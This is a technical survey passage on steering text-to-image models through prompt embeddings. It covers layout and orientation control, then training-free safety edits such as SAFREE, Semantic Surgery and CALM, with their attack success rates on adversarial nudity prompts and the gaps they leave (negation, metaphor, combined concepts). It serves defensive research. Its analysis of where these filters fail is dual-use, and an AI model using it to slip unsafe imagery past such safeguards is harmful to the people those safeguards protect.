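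Wang and colleagues show examples of successful edits but give no success rate. The mechanism was also fragile. Adding "the" before the second shape cut relation accuracy from 0.808 to 0.498, because the extra word happened to shift the embedding along the relation directions. A version with CLIP showed no such drop. They did not try the vector edit on PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained on real pictures, which exceeded trivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs. For the prompt it handled best, most of the spatial information was in the relation word, so editing the second noun might have less effect in that model.

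### Orientation and viewpoint as tokens

Orientation is continuous, and prompts often fail to convey it. *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens* (Lu, Fowlkes and Berg, 2026) shows three GPT-5 images of a white sedan. The prompts specified different angles, but the car has nearly the same orientation in all three.

Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continuous 3D Words for Text-to-Image Generation*, convert a number, such as an angle, into a token. Like the learned token in textual inversion, it enters before the text encoder, but a two-layer network $g_\phi$ computes it from the number $a$. The training pictures are renderings of a 3D model, so the exact value of $a$ is known for each. The objective is

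$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|S_\theta\big(\hat I_a,\,P(T_O,g_\phi(a))\big)-I_a\big\|^2$$

where $I_a$ is a rendering, $\hat I_a$ is the same picture with noise, $T_O$ is a token for the object in it, $P$ is the text encoder and $S_\theta$ is the generator. The method learns $T_O$ first, because otherwise it tends to treat each angle as a different object. When Cheng and colleagues skipped this stage and trained on a dog, a prompt for a truck produced a dog.

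The minimum is over $\theta$ as well as $\phi$, so training also changes weights. Cheng and colleagues use LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the generator and the text encoder. The results therefore do not show what the token could do without these weight changes.

Twenty people compared Continuous 3D Words with two settings of ControlNet, which guides generation with a depth map or a sketch. They ranked the pictures by how well each matched the prompt and the requested attributes. Continuous 3D Words came first in 55.4% of cases on average, and in 52.5% in the two tests that included orientation. Cheng and colleagues did not measure orientation errors in degrees.

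Parihar, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did measure them in *Compass Control*, on scenes with one object. Random orientations would be off by 90° on average.

| Method | What it trains | Average error | Requested object present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViewNeTI | token network | 34° | 92.0% |
| Continuous 3D Words | token network, LoRA in generator and text encoder | 29° | 73.2% |
| Compass Control | token network, LoRA in generator | 11° | 96.8% |

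ViewNeTI, from *Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023), comes closest to control through embeddings alone, because it keeps Stable Diffusion frozen and trains only the network that computes the token. Its error of 34° is much better than chance but too large for precise work, and its images often had black backgrounds like those in the training renderings. The comparison somewhat favours Compass Control, because Parihar and colleagues adapted ViewNeTI from camera views to object orientation, and trained Continuous 3D Words on a single car but their own method on ten objects.

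Compass Control puts a separate orientation token before each noun, so a cup and a book can face different ways. The token controls only orientation, so the method also needs a rough box to set each object's position. A mask keeps image positions outside the box from attending to the object's noun or orientation token. Without the mask, orientation control was poor and objects began to blend.

Lu and colleagues go further and compute a token from five camera parameters, including height and distance, but they also fine-tune the generator, Harmon. In a test on 37 objects, their average error in horizontal angle was 18.11°, compared with 31.07° for Compass Control, and their median error was 7.63°. When the prompt asked for Santa Claus, a dolphin or a rabbit, Compass Control drew something like one of its training objects 94.2% of the time. Lu and colleagues' method also made Harmon follow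 prompts less well, and its score for drawing objects in the requested colour fell from 92.6 to 76.6.

### Placing objects with boxes

A box tells the generator directly where an object should go. For our request, the user of Chen and colleagues' method draws one box on the left for "cup" and another on the right for "book". The conditioning embedding stays as it was, and nothing needs training. If $A_{ui}$ is the attention that image position $u$ gives to token $i$, the method measures how much of the token's attention lies outside its box $B$:

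$$E=\left(1-\frac{\sum_{u\in B}A_{ui}}{\sum_u A_{ui}}\right)^2$$

$E$ is 0.49 if 30% of the attention to "cup" falls inside the left box, and 0.01 if 90% does. To lower $E$, the method changes the noisy picture by gradient descent five times at each of the first ten denoising steps. This roughly doubles generation time, from 4 to 8 seconds.

On VISOR, the share of correct arrangements among pictures with both objects rose from 62.98% to 95.95%. Both objects were present in 40.01% of pictures, up from 29.86%. At these rates, 100 attempts at our request would give about 40 pictures with both objects, almost all with the cup on the left. Far more pictures still failed because an object was missing than because one was misplaced. RRNet's scores cannot be compared directly with these because they come from other prompts and another version of Stable Diffusion.

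Later methods use the same channel without boxes. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) replaces the formula for $E$ with a trained classifier of spatial relations, whose gradients correct the noisy image. It handles scenes with up to five objects and three relations. *ORIGEN* (2025) uses training-free guidance to set an object's orientation.

Laytrol instead gives FLUX.1-dev a trained branch for layout. For each object, it adds an encoding of the box $b_i$ to the token embeddings of a short description $p_i$:

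$$c_i=\text{T5}(p_i)+W_0\,g(b_i)$$

Laytrol trains the network $g$ and the matrix $W_0$. The result resembles an embedding edit with a steering vector for each box. Because the original FLUX was not trained to interpret such vectors, Laytrol feeds these layout tokens into a trainable copy of FLUX's blocks, which adds its output to the image features. FLUX itself stays frozen and also receives the ordinary prompt. Each layout token takes the position of its box's centre instead of $(0,0)$.

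Huang and colleagues measured placement by mIoU, the average ratio of the area shared by the requested box and the object's actual box to the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that is off by a tenth of its width scores about 82 out of 100. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, Laytrol scored 80.08, slightly above the 79.71 of GLIGEN, a method from 2023. In shorter training runs, starting the branch from FLUX's own weights raised mIoU from 64.92 to 75.68. Adding only the box-centre positions raised it to 67.02, so the branch evidently has to learn how to use coordinates.

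For prompts without boxes, such as ours, GPT-4o first proposed a layout. With these layouts, the spatial score rose from plain FLUX's 28.63 to 47.40, although part of the gain may come from GPT-4o's planning. Generation took 6.4 seconds instead of 2.9.

*DEIG* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2026) focuses on objects with long descriptions, such as "a white cup with blue stripes and a gold rim". A frozen T5 model encodes each description, and a trained module compresses the result into a few vectors and combines them with the coordinates of the object's box. New attention layers pass this information to the picture, and a mask stops one object's description from affecting another's box. The generator's original attention layers stay frozen.

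DEIG reached an mIoU of 62.64 on MIG-Bench, where the best earlier method reached 56.44, and 79 on its own benchmark. On a third benchmark, it placed objects less accurately than the older InstanceDiffusion, with an average precision of 0.34 against 0.40. Its advantage is clearest in details such as the colours of people's clothes, for which it scored 0.75 and the best earlier method 0.31 when checked by Qwen2.5-VL.

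## Removing an unsafe concept from a prompt embedding

An edit that adds a smile or swaps a cat for a dog is useful even if it sometimes fails. A safety control has to work almost every time, including when the user doesn't want it to, and it should leave harmless requests alone. The argument that embedding edits can be a precise control of this kind has five premises:

1. The unwanted concept occupies a known direction or subspace of the embedding space.
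2. The embedding shows whether a prompt contains the concept.
3. Removing the concept leaves the rest of the request intact.
4. The generator will not produce the concept unasked.
5. Users cannot replace the edited embedding with one of their own.

If all five premises held, an operator could block one kind of content without retraining anything or degrading other pictures. The first two concern mainly the text encoder. The edit removes the wrong thing if premise 1 is false, and it changes the wrong prompts if premise 2 is false.

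### SAFREE's two projections

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, take premise 1 quite literally. An operator lists several phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. Their span is the concept subspace, and the matrix that projects onto it is

$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

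For any vector $x$, $P_Cx$ is the part inside the subspace and $(I-P_C)x$ is the rest.

SAFREE then looks for the tokens responsible for the concept. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the remaining token embeddings to get $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how far this average lies from the subspace:

$$d_i=\big\|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\|$$

If leaving out token $i$ moves the average away from the concept, the token probably contributed to the concept. SAFREE edits a token if its distance $d_i$ exceeds the mean of the other tokens' distances by more than 1%.

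In this example, the prompt "man bleeding snow" has three tokens, with invented three-dimensional embeddings $(0,5,0)$ for "man", $(5,0,0)$ for "bleeding" and $(3,4,0)$ for "snow". The embedding of "snow" overlaps with that of "bleeding" because the encoder's attention has mixed in some of the earlier word's meaning. The concept subspace is the line through $u=(0.8,0,0.6)$.

| Token left out | Average of the other two | Distance $d_i$ | Threshold | Edit? |
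| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | (4, 2, 0) | 3.12 | 3.79 | no |
| bleeding | (1.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.59 | 3.05 | yes |
| snow | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | 2.92 | 3.90 | no |

SAFREE replaces the embedding of "bleeding" with

$$p_i'=P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p_i$$

where $P_{\mathcal I}$ projects onto the span of the prompt's own averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$. The first projection turns $(5,0,0)$ into $(1.8,0,-2.4)$, which contains nothing along $u$. The second should keep the result close to the original prompt. Since every vector in this prompt has a zero in third place, it gives $(1.8,0,0)$.

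The second projection restores some of the concept. The component along $u$ was 4 at the start, 0 after the first projection and 1.44 at the end. With a single concept direction, the fraction that remains equals the share of $u$'s squared length outside the prompt's span, which is 0.36 here. "Snow" also keeps its full component of 2.4 because SAFREE did not select it, so the three tokens together still contain 3.84 of the original 6.4. Real embeddings will give other proportions, but the formulas do not guarantee that the concept is fully removed from an edited token or from the prompt as a whole.

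The selection rule also has two weaknesses. First, the distance $d_i$ ignores everything inside the concept subspace, so the rule selects tokens with little *outside* it. If all token embeddings have equal length, these are also the tokens with the most inside it, but otherwise a token with a short embedding unrelated to bleeding could also exceed the threshold. Second, the rule compares tokens only with others in the same prompt. If a harmless prompt gives distances of 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1, SAFREE edits the third token. The rule can find the token closest to the concept, but it can't detect whether the prompt contains the concept at all, which premise 2 requires.

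Yoon and colleagues add a mechanism to protect harmless prompts. It uses the edited embedding only up to denoising step

$$t'=10\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

where $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the prompt embedding with every token projected. The idea is to edit for longer when the projection changes the prompt a lot. However, the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so $t'$ is 5 even if the projection changes nothing, and about 7 if the two embeddings are perpendicular. By this formula, dangerous and harmless prompts get almost the same treatment once SAFREE has selected a token.

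The full system also alters denoising. At each affected step, it compares the image features under the original and edited embeddings, and weakens low-frequency features that the edited embedding has amplified. The published results therefore reflect the combined effect of the embedding edit and the change to denoising.

SAFREE works well on ordinary unsafe prompts. On I2P, a benchmark of inappropriate prompts from the website lexica.art, it cut the rate of unsafe pictures from 0.178 to 0.034 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 0.103 for the weight edit UCE. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. Finding roughly the right tokens seems to matter more than removing exactly the right subspace. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the selected tokens with an empty embedding instead of projecting them, the method suppressed nudity about as well on adversarial prompts,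 with somewhat worse picture quality.

As evidence for premise 2, Yoon and colleagues show that adversarial nudity prompts lie closer to the nudity subspace than ordinary photo captions do. But adversarial prompts are often odd strings of words, so the two groups differ in more than nudity. A stricter test would compare prompts for clothed and unclothed people in otherwise identical scenes.

### Comparing unsafe and safe concepts

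*PurifyGen* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares each token with two fixed lists, one of unsafe concepts and one of safe counterparts, such as "modesty" for nudity. A token counts as risky if it lies closer to the unsafe set than to the safe one. In the paper's example, "a man gets killed", only "killed" should count as risky.

The printed formulas have mismatched matrix dimensions, but single directions can illustrate the idea. Let $(1,0,0)$ be unsafe and $(0,1,0)$ safe, and let the embedding of "killed" be $(4,1,2)$. The token is risky because it is closer to the unsafe line (distance 2.24) than to the safe line (4.47). PurifyGen removes the unsafe part, which leaves $(0,1,2)$, and then adds the original token's safe part, $(0,1,0)$, to get $(0,2,2)$. This strengthens whatever safe meaning the token already had. If a token has no safe part, this step adds nothing, so the method cannot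 supply a harmless substitute for "killed".

Every token gets a label, even one unrelated to both lists. An embedding of $(0.2,0.1,5)$ narrowly counts as risky, but the edit only changes it to $(0,0.2,5)$. With one direction on each side, mislabeling a neutral token therefore changes its embedding only slightly. Longer lists span more of the space, so the edit can remove more by mistake.

On I2P, PurifyGen's unsafe rate was 0.028, slightly below SAFREE's 0.034. The wider comparison is doubtful. For one set of adversarial prompts, Cao and colleagues list a rate of 0.295 for SAFREE and 0.126 for PurifyGen, but Yoon and colleagues measured 0.114 for SAFREE. The PurifyGen paper also reports 0.295 for its own method without the safe part, and the other numbers are nearly identical too, so the 0.295 may not describe the original SAFREE.

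### A presence score for the whole prompt

Both methods select individual tokens, although attention spreads a word's meaning across the sequence. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, edit the whole sequence instead. They define a concept's direction as the embedding of a phrase for it minus the embedding of an empty prompt:

$$\Delta e=E(\text{concept})-E(\text{empty})$$

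They then compute the cosine similarity $c$ between the prompt's embedding $e$ and this direction, and convert it into a presence score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\rho=\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{c-\beta}{\gamma}\right),\qquad e'=e-\hat\rho\,\Delta e\ \text{ if }\hat\rho\ge 0.5$$

If the score is below 0.5, the embedding does not change. The threshold $\beta$ depends on the kind of concept, and $\gamma=0.02$ sets how steeply the score rises.

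If $\beta$ is 0.10, for example, a cosine of 0.14 gives $\text{sigmoid}(2)=0.88$, so the method subtracts 88% of the concept's vector. A cosine of 0.06 gives $\text{sigmoid}(-2)=0.12$, so the method makes no edit. A difference of 0.08 in cosine separates removing most of the vector from removing none of it, so the score works more as an on/off switch than as a measure of how strongly the prompt expresses the concept.

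The experiments used negative thresholds: −0.12 for objects, −0.06 for nudity and as low as −0.30 elsewhere. They are probably negative because the method subtracts the empty prompt's embedding from the concept's embedding but not from the prompt's. Suppose the empty prompt is $(10,0)$ and "airplane" is $(9,3)$, so that $\Delta e=(-1,3)$. A prompt with an airplane, $(9,2)$, then has a cosine of −0.10 with $\Delta e$, and a prompt without one, $(9,0)$, has −0.32. A threshold between these two negative values still separates the prompts. However, someone has to find a suitable threshold for each kind of concept.

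Subtraction also differs from projection in that it can remove too little or too much of the concept. If $\Delta e=(2,0)$ and the score is 1, subtraction changes $(3,4)$ to $(1,4)$, which still contains some of the concept, and changes $(1,4)$ to $(-1,4)$, which overshoots. Projection would give $(0,4)$ in both cases. Subtraction assumes that the concept appears in every prompt at about the strength of the reference phrase.

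The subtraction presumably runs row by row, since the two sequences have the same shape. In CLIP's embedding of "airplane", the word is in row 2, and the 75 rows after it hold the end marker and padding. In "a photo of an airplane", the word is in row 6. The edit therefore subtracts the main vector for "airplane" from the row for "a", and subtracts only a padding vector, which holds a trace of the concept, from the row for "airplane". This can still work in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only generator in these tests, because that model relies heavily on the end marker and padding. The padding matters much less in SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so the subtraction may be less effective there.

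To remove several concepts, Xiong and colleagues encode a single phrase listing the ones present in the prompt and subtract its vector. Subtracting a separate vector for each of two concepts would remove their shared meaning twice. For example, if "gull" is $(4,1,0)$ and "sparrow" is $(4,0,1)$, where the first number represents "bird", subtracting both removes 8 units of "bird" from a prompt that may contain only 4. In one example, they erased both animals from "dog and cat playing together". The combined phrase produced a picture of children playing, while the sum of separate vectors produced a muddled image.

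The main test erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. The first two columns of the table show how often the erased object still appeared, so lower is better. The third shows how often the other nine objects appeared on request. The H-score combines completeness (how fully the edit removes the concept) with locality (how little it affects everything else).

| Method | Simple prompts | Paraphrases | Other objects | H-score |
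| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.33% | – |
| MACE (changes weights) | 0.4% | 13.8% | 79.09% | 87.13 |
| Receler (changes the generator) | 2.5% | 10.0% | 81.58% | 88.74 |
| Semantic Surgery, text only | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.38% | 92.18 |
| Semantic Surgery, with image detector | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.56% | 93.58 |

The version with an image detector checks the finished picture and, if the object is still there, generates a second picture with a stronger edit. Even without the detector, the embedding edit beats both alternatives overall and has no measurable effect on the other objects. Premises 1 and 2 are well supported for concrete nouns.

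On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, the embedding edit reduced nudity detections from 751 to 47 without the image detector and to 1 with it, compared with 82 for SAFREE. The 47 is the fairer measure of the edit. The detector, NudeNet, both triggered the second attempt and counted the final detections, so the result of 1 partly reflects repeated attempts to pass the same test. The counts also include armpits, bellies and feet, which made up 387 of the original 751 detections.

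Xiong and colleagues tested premise 2 directly with four concepts: "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". For each, a program filled templates to produce 100 prompts with the concept, 100 with a synonym and 100 with an unrelated word of the same type. The cosines of the unrelated prompts barely overlapped with those of the other two groups.

Less direct wording brings prompts closer to the threshold. The object test included paraphrases such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". When Xiong and colleagues raised the score required for editing from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of pictures showing the erased object rose from 6.4% to 24.2% for paraphrases, but only from 4.0% to 4.5% for simple prompts. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a cosine 0.06 above the threshold, so roughly 18% of the paraphrases probably lay within that margin.

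The rate of false alarms depends on the concept. Erasing 100 artists' styles left FID and CLIP score on 30,000 ordinary captions exactly the same as for the unedited model, so the text score can hardly ever have triggered an edit. Erasing nudity lowered the CLIP score from 31.34 to 30.75 and FID from 14.04 to 12.2, so the text score or the image detector must have triggered edits on a fair number of harmless captions.

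### Directions from words and directions from pictures

SAFREE, PurifyGen and Semantic Surgery derive the concept's direction from phrases. That direction reflects where the encoder places the words, but the generator may also respond to other directions. Smiling, for example, seems to have at least two nearly perpendicular directions. If nudity also has several unrelated directions, removing one leaves the others.

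The mismatch could be worse in a generator whose weights have already been edited. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this argument against negative-prompt guidance, including SAFREE's. Developers train an "unlearned" model to forget a concept, which may break the link between the word and the content without removing the model's ability to draw that content. The word's embedding is then a poor guide to what needs blocking. The paper also describes how to learn a concept's embedding from example images, as textual inversion learns a token.

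Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, go further and do without a fixed direction. During denoising, they estimate the finished picture $\bar x_0$ from the current noisy one and rate it with a safety function $g$. They then move the embedding in whichever direction raises the rating fastest:

$$e\leftarrow e+\eta\,\nabla_e\,g\big(\bar x_0(x_t,e)\big)$$

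The number $\eta$ sets the step size. If raising the first number in the embedding by 0.1 would improve the rating by 0.05, and changing the second would have no effect, the gradient is $(0.5,0)$. With $\eta=2$, the method adds $(1,0)$. The direction may differ for the next picture or denoising step.

This method replaces premise 1 with the weaker assumption that a small change to the embedding can make the picture safer. It doesn't need premise 2, because it checks the predicted picture for unsafe content. The safety function must still detect that content. Na and colleagues use NudeNet's detections for nudity and, for violence, the CLIP similarity between the picture and a violent description.

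An alternative is to apply the gradient directly to the noisy picture and leave the embedding unchanged. In the paper's tests this did more damage, probably because an edited embedding still acts through the generator, which favors plausible pictures, while a direct change can push the picture toward anything that satisfies the safety function. On ordinary captions, with nudity as the target, FID was 22.00 for embedding guidance and 26.90 for direct guidance, compared with 23.22 for the unedited model and 28.39 for SAFREE. Embedding guidance still had some effect on harmless requests, lowering the CLIP score from 31.96 to 31.14.

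The method is slow and uses a lot of memory because each gradient has to pass back through the generator. At full precision, it needed 45.4 GB of memory instead of 8.23 GB, and a batch of four pictures took between 24 and 51 seconds, depending on the settings, instead of 16. Half precision cut the memory to 22.8 GB. SAFREE needed 13.6 GB and 23 seconds. The text-only version of Semantic Surgery added 0.1 seconds per picture in Xiong and colleagues' own tests, which used different hardware.

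### A learned safety token

Another way to avoid premise 2 is to edit every prompt. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends learned tokens that act as a standing safety instruction, one each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. Each token is an input word vector, as in textual inversion.

Training uses pairs of pictures, an unsafe one and a version in which an image editor has changed only the unsafe parts. If $L_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $L_{\text{safe}}$ are the generator's errors in predicting the noise in these two pictures, the objective for an unsafe prompt is, in simplified form,

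$$\min_v\ (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{safe}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The token's vector $v$ should make the generator good at denoising the safe version and bad at denoising the unsafe one. Training also keeps the ordinary denoising error low for harmless prompts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the token pushes the generator away from unsafe pictures.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the four safety tokens come after the user's words, so CLIP's causal mask prevents them from changing the embeddings of those words. They can act only through their own embeddings and those of the end marker and padding. The embedding of an unsafe word therefore reaches the generator unchanged, and the safety tokens have to outweigh it.

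Across the four categories, the average share of unsafe pictures fell from 39.21% to 5.84%. Results were best for sexual content (71.17% to 1.50%) and worst for political content (36.17% to 12.17%). A second automated judge gave a similar average of 6.18%, but Yuan and colleagues did no large-scale human evaluation, so mistakes that both judges share would go unnoticed. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.52 to 25.96, and generation took almost no extra time.

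A further test casts doubt on the idea that each concept has its own direction. Yuan and colleagues trained a fifth token for self-harm, which cut the rate of unsafe pictures in that category from 44.50% to 23.50%. The four existing tokens, none of them trained on self-harm, cut it to 14.50%, and all five together cut it to 10.33%. The tokens apparently learn a broad tendency towards safer pictures as well as anything specific to their category. This helps with harms nobody has listed, but it makes the tokens an imprecise way to remove a single concept.

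### Negation, metaphor and combinations

Good results on nouns don't show that concepts in general can be measured and subtracted like quantities. Xiong and colleagues concede that this assumption may be weaker for abstract, entangled or metaphorical concepts, such as a feeling of nostalgia. Their templates contain the concept, a synonym or an unrelated word, so they don't test negation or meanings that depend on a combination of words. None of the other four methods has a separate test of these cases either, but one can still infer from the formulas where the methods are likely to fail.

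Take "a street with no blood". In a purely additive space, "no" would contribute the same vector $n$ to every phrase:

$$E(\text{no blood})=E(\text{blood})+n,\qquad E(\text{no snow})=E(\text{snow})+n$$

To cancel the score for blood, $n$ would have to point away from blood. But then "blood on the road and no snow" would also get a lower score for blood, although it asks for blood. Handling negation correctly requires an interaction between "no" and the word it applies to. A text encoder can compute such interactions because attention is not additive. Whether a given encoder does so well enough for the presence score has to be measured.

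Removing blood from "a street with no blood" still gives the user what they asked for. Missing a concept that the prompt describes only by what is absent is a more serious mistake. Suppose an operator wants to erase baldness, and the prompt is "a man without hair". The word "hair" might even be on PurifyGen's list of safe concepts, and "without" is close to neither the safe list nor the unsafe one. A method that labels tokens one by one could easily let both words through, while a score for the whole prompt is more likely to detect baldness if the encoder has combined them.

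Because of CLIP's causal mask, a token's embedding can't reflect the words after it, even when those words determine whether it is metaphorical. The embedding of "killed" is therefore identical in "the comedian killed the audience" and "the comedian killed the burglar". PurifyGen labels each token by its own embedding, so it must treat "killed" the same way in both prompts, either missing the violent use or editing the harmless one. Semantic Surgery could in principle tell the prompts apart because its score includes the later tokens. Encoders without a causal mask, such as T5, let the embedding of "killed" reflect the later words, but that doesn't guarantee a correct reading.

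Combinations of harmless concepts are the hardest case. A named politician and handcuffs are each harmless, but a realistic picture of the politician in handcuffs could be disinformation. Suppose a linear score assigns 0.5 to each concept and triggers an edit at 0.8. The combination then triggers an edit, but neither concept does alone. However, if the scores add up, a picture of two politicians shaking hands also triggers an edit.

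Removal is a bigger problem than detection. Subtracting the vector for "politician in handcuffs" takes away both the politician and the handcuffs, so it damages two harmless parts of the request. A developer could try to isolate what only the combination adds:

$$i=E(\text{both})-E(\text{politician})-E(\text{handcuffs})+E(\text{empty})$$

Subtracting $i$ would leave the politician and the handcuffs in the embedding, and the generator could still draw them together. Kaplan's group found that words in FLUX seldom leave visible traces in each other's embeddings, so $i$ may often be small. When it is small, the harm comes from two ordinary things appearing in the same picture, and there is no separate unsafe direction to remove. A safety function that rates the predicted picture, as in Na and colleagues' method, could detect the two together, but only if someone has built a test for that combination.

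## What safety edits miss and what they disturb

Premise 3 was that removing a concept leaves the rest of the request intact, and premise 4 was that the generator will not produce the concept unasked. Even if the edit finds the right direction in the right prompt, premise 3 can fail because that direction also encodes other parts of the request, and premise 4 can fail because the generator adds the concept by itself.

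### Completeness and locality

Xiong and colleagues define the two goals of an edit as probabilities. Let $I_0$ be a picture made from the original embedding, $I$ one made from the edited embedding, and $\mathcal C$ the set of concepts to erase. Completeness requires

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal C\subseteq\text{Concepts}(I)\big)\le\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$$

and locality requires, for every other concept $c$,

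$$\big|\Pr(c\in\text{Concepts}(I))-\Pr(c\in\text{Concepts}(I_0))\big|\le\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

If dogs appear in 90% of the pictures for a prompt before the edit and in 86% afterwards, the edit is local for dogs at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.03.

As written, the completeness formula is too lenient when the set to be erased contains several concepts. If an operator wants to erase guns and blood, a picture with blood but no gun passes, because only pictures that contain the whole set count as failures. The locality formula is too strict, because erasing trees has to make leaves and forests rarer as well, although neither is in the set. Someone has to decide which related concepts an edit should preserve, and the result of a locality test depends heavily on that choice.

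Xiong and colleagues also require that a small change to the prompt's embedding have only a small effect on the edited embedding. Their method fails this requirement at its threshold, a presence score of 0.5, where the edit jumps from subtracting nothing to subtracting half of the concept's vector.

### One subspace for many harms

An operator who wants to block several kinds of content could put all the phrases for them into one concept subspace. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested in October 2026 whether this can work. They took seven categories (harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence), had a language model write 30 words or short phrases for each, and computed CLIP's pooled embedding of every phrase. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a subspace, the subspace's coverage of an embedding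 $x$ is

$$\text{Cov}(x;U)=\frac{\|U^{\top}x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

For $x=(3,4)$ and a subspace that consists of the first axis, the coverage is 9/25, or 0.36.

The subspace for a category depends a lot on the phrases chosen. When two separate lists of five phrases were drawn for the same category, the resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.34 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). With ten phrases per list, the average was 0.56. Harmless categories gave similar values, 0.37 and 0.62, so this is a general problem of short lists.

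The subspaces of different unsafe categories barely overlapped. The average overlap was 0.028, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. A subspace that Park and colleagues built from six categories covered the seventh much less well than those six, and adding dimensions did not eliminate the difference.

To estimate how many directions a set of phrases needs, they used its effective rank. If $p_j$ is the share of the embeddings' variation along direction $j$, the effective rank is

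$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

Two equally important directions give an effective rank of 2, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. In a space of 768 dimensions, single categories had an effective rank of around 22, and all seven together reached 187. Both values are close to the maximum, which is 29 for a category of 30 phrases and 209 for all 210 phrases. Any list of assorted phrases would probably score high too. These results rule out a compact subspace for all harms, but they don't show that unsafe phrases are unusually scattered.

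Removing so many directions also affects harmless content. Park and colleagues collected 150 harmless terms from fields close to the unsafe categories, such as combat sports, military history, film stunts, emergency medicine and butchery. They trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe phrases from general harmless ones such as "mountain". It correctly flagged 94.5% of the unsafe phrases it had not seen in training. It also wrongly flagged 3.4% of the general harmless terms and 27% of the harmless terms from neighbouring fields.

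Part of that 27% is unavoidable, because "bleeding" and "skinning" appear on both the unsafe and the harmless lists, and a classifier gives the same word the same label. The classifier also was not trained on neighbouring terms, so a better-trained one might flag fewer of them.

In the last test, Park and colleagues projected the unsafe subspace out of each embedding and checked how many of a term's ten nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary were still among its nearest afterwards. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended, followed by the neighbouring terms and then the general ones. Removing a larger subspace did more damage to both harmless groups. The trends were the same with T5 and with the larger OpenCLIP encoder from SDXL, although T5's embeddings changed more overall.

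This is strong evidence against premise 3 for neighbouring concepts, at least when an edit uses one large subspace. The evidence is weaker for an edit aimed only at nudity, which needs fewer directions. The tests also used pooled embeddings of short phrases, whereas SAFREE edits the token embeddings of whole prompts.

### Moving towards a harmless counterpart

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, also called CALM, replaces the single subspace with 210 pairs of phrases. Each pair combines an unsafe phrase with a harmless one that is close to it, such as "bleeding" with "redness" or "combat" with "competition". For a prompt embedding $x$, pair $i$ gives the margin

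$$m_i=\cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of the unsafe phrase and $b_i$ that of the harmless one. CALM combines the 30 margins of a category into one score that gives the largest margins the most weight. It then applies corrections for at most three categories with positive scores. If no score is positive, the prompt goes through unchanged.

This test is rather sensitive. If half of a category's margins are 0.1 and the other half are −0.1, the score is about 0.04, which is enough for CALM to edit the prompt even though it leans equally towards both sides.

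For each active category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe and harmless embeddings to get a direction $q$ of length 1. A token embedding $h$ has to lie slightly on the harmless side, with $q\cdot h\le-0.05\,\|h\|$. CALM moves each token that violates this condition to the nearest point that satisfies it. With $q=(1,0)$, this compares with an ordinary projection as follows:

| Token embedding | After projection | After CALM |
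| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (−0.25, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−0.20, 4) |
| (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1, 4) |

Projection moves the third token even though it was already on the harmless side, while CALM leaves it unchanged. But CALM slightly changes the second token, which has no component along $q$.

CALM also acts during the first 30% of denoising. It compares the generator's noise predictions for the unsafe phrases with those for their harmless partners, and removes from the guidance the part that points towards the unsafe ones. Its results therefore come from both this step and the embedding edit. In an ablation on samples of only 30 prompts, leaving out either part made CALM less effective. Projection with one pooled subspace had an attack success rate of 45.6%, compared with 6.7% for the full method.

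The next table shows attack success rates on Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity.

| Generator | No safeguard | SAFREE | CALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| SDXL | 69.6% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA 1.5 | 39.2% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

CALM beats SAFREE everywhere, but it works much better on Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, than on the newer generators. On FLUX.1, more than 40% of prompts still succeeded, and the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.286. The choice of phrases also matters. When two other language models wrote the phrase pairs, the success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell to 3.8% with one and 1.0% with the other.

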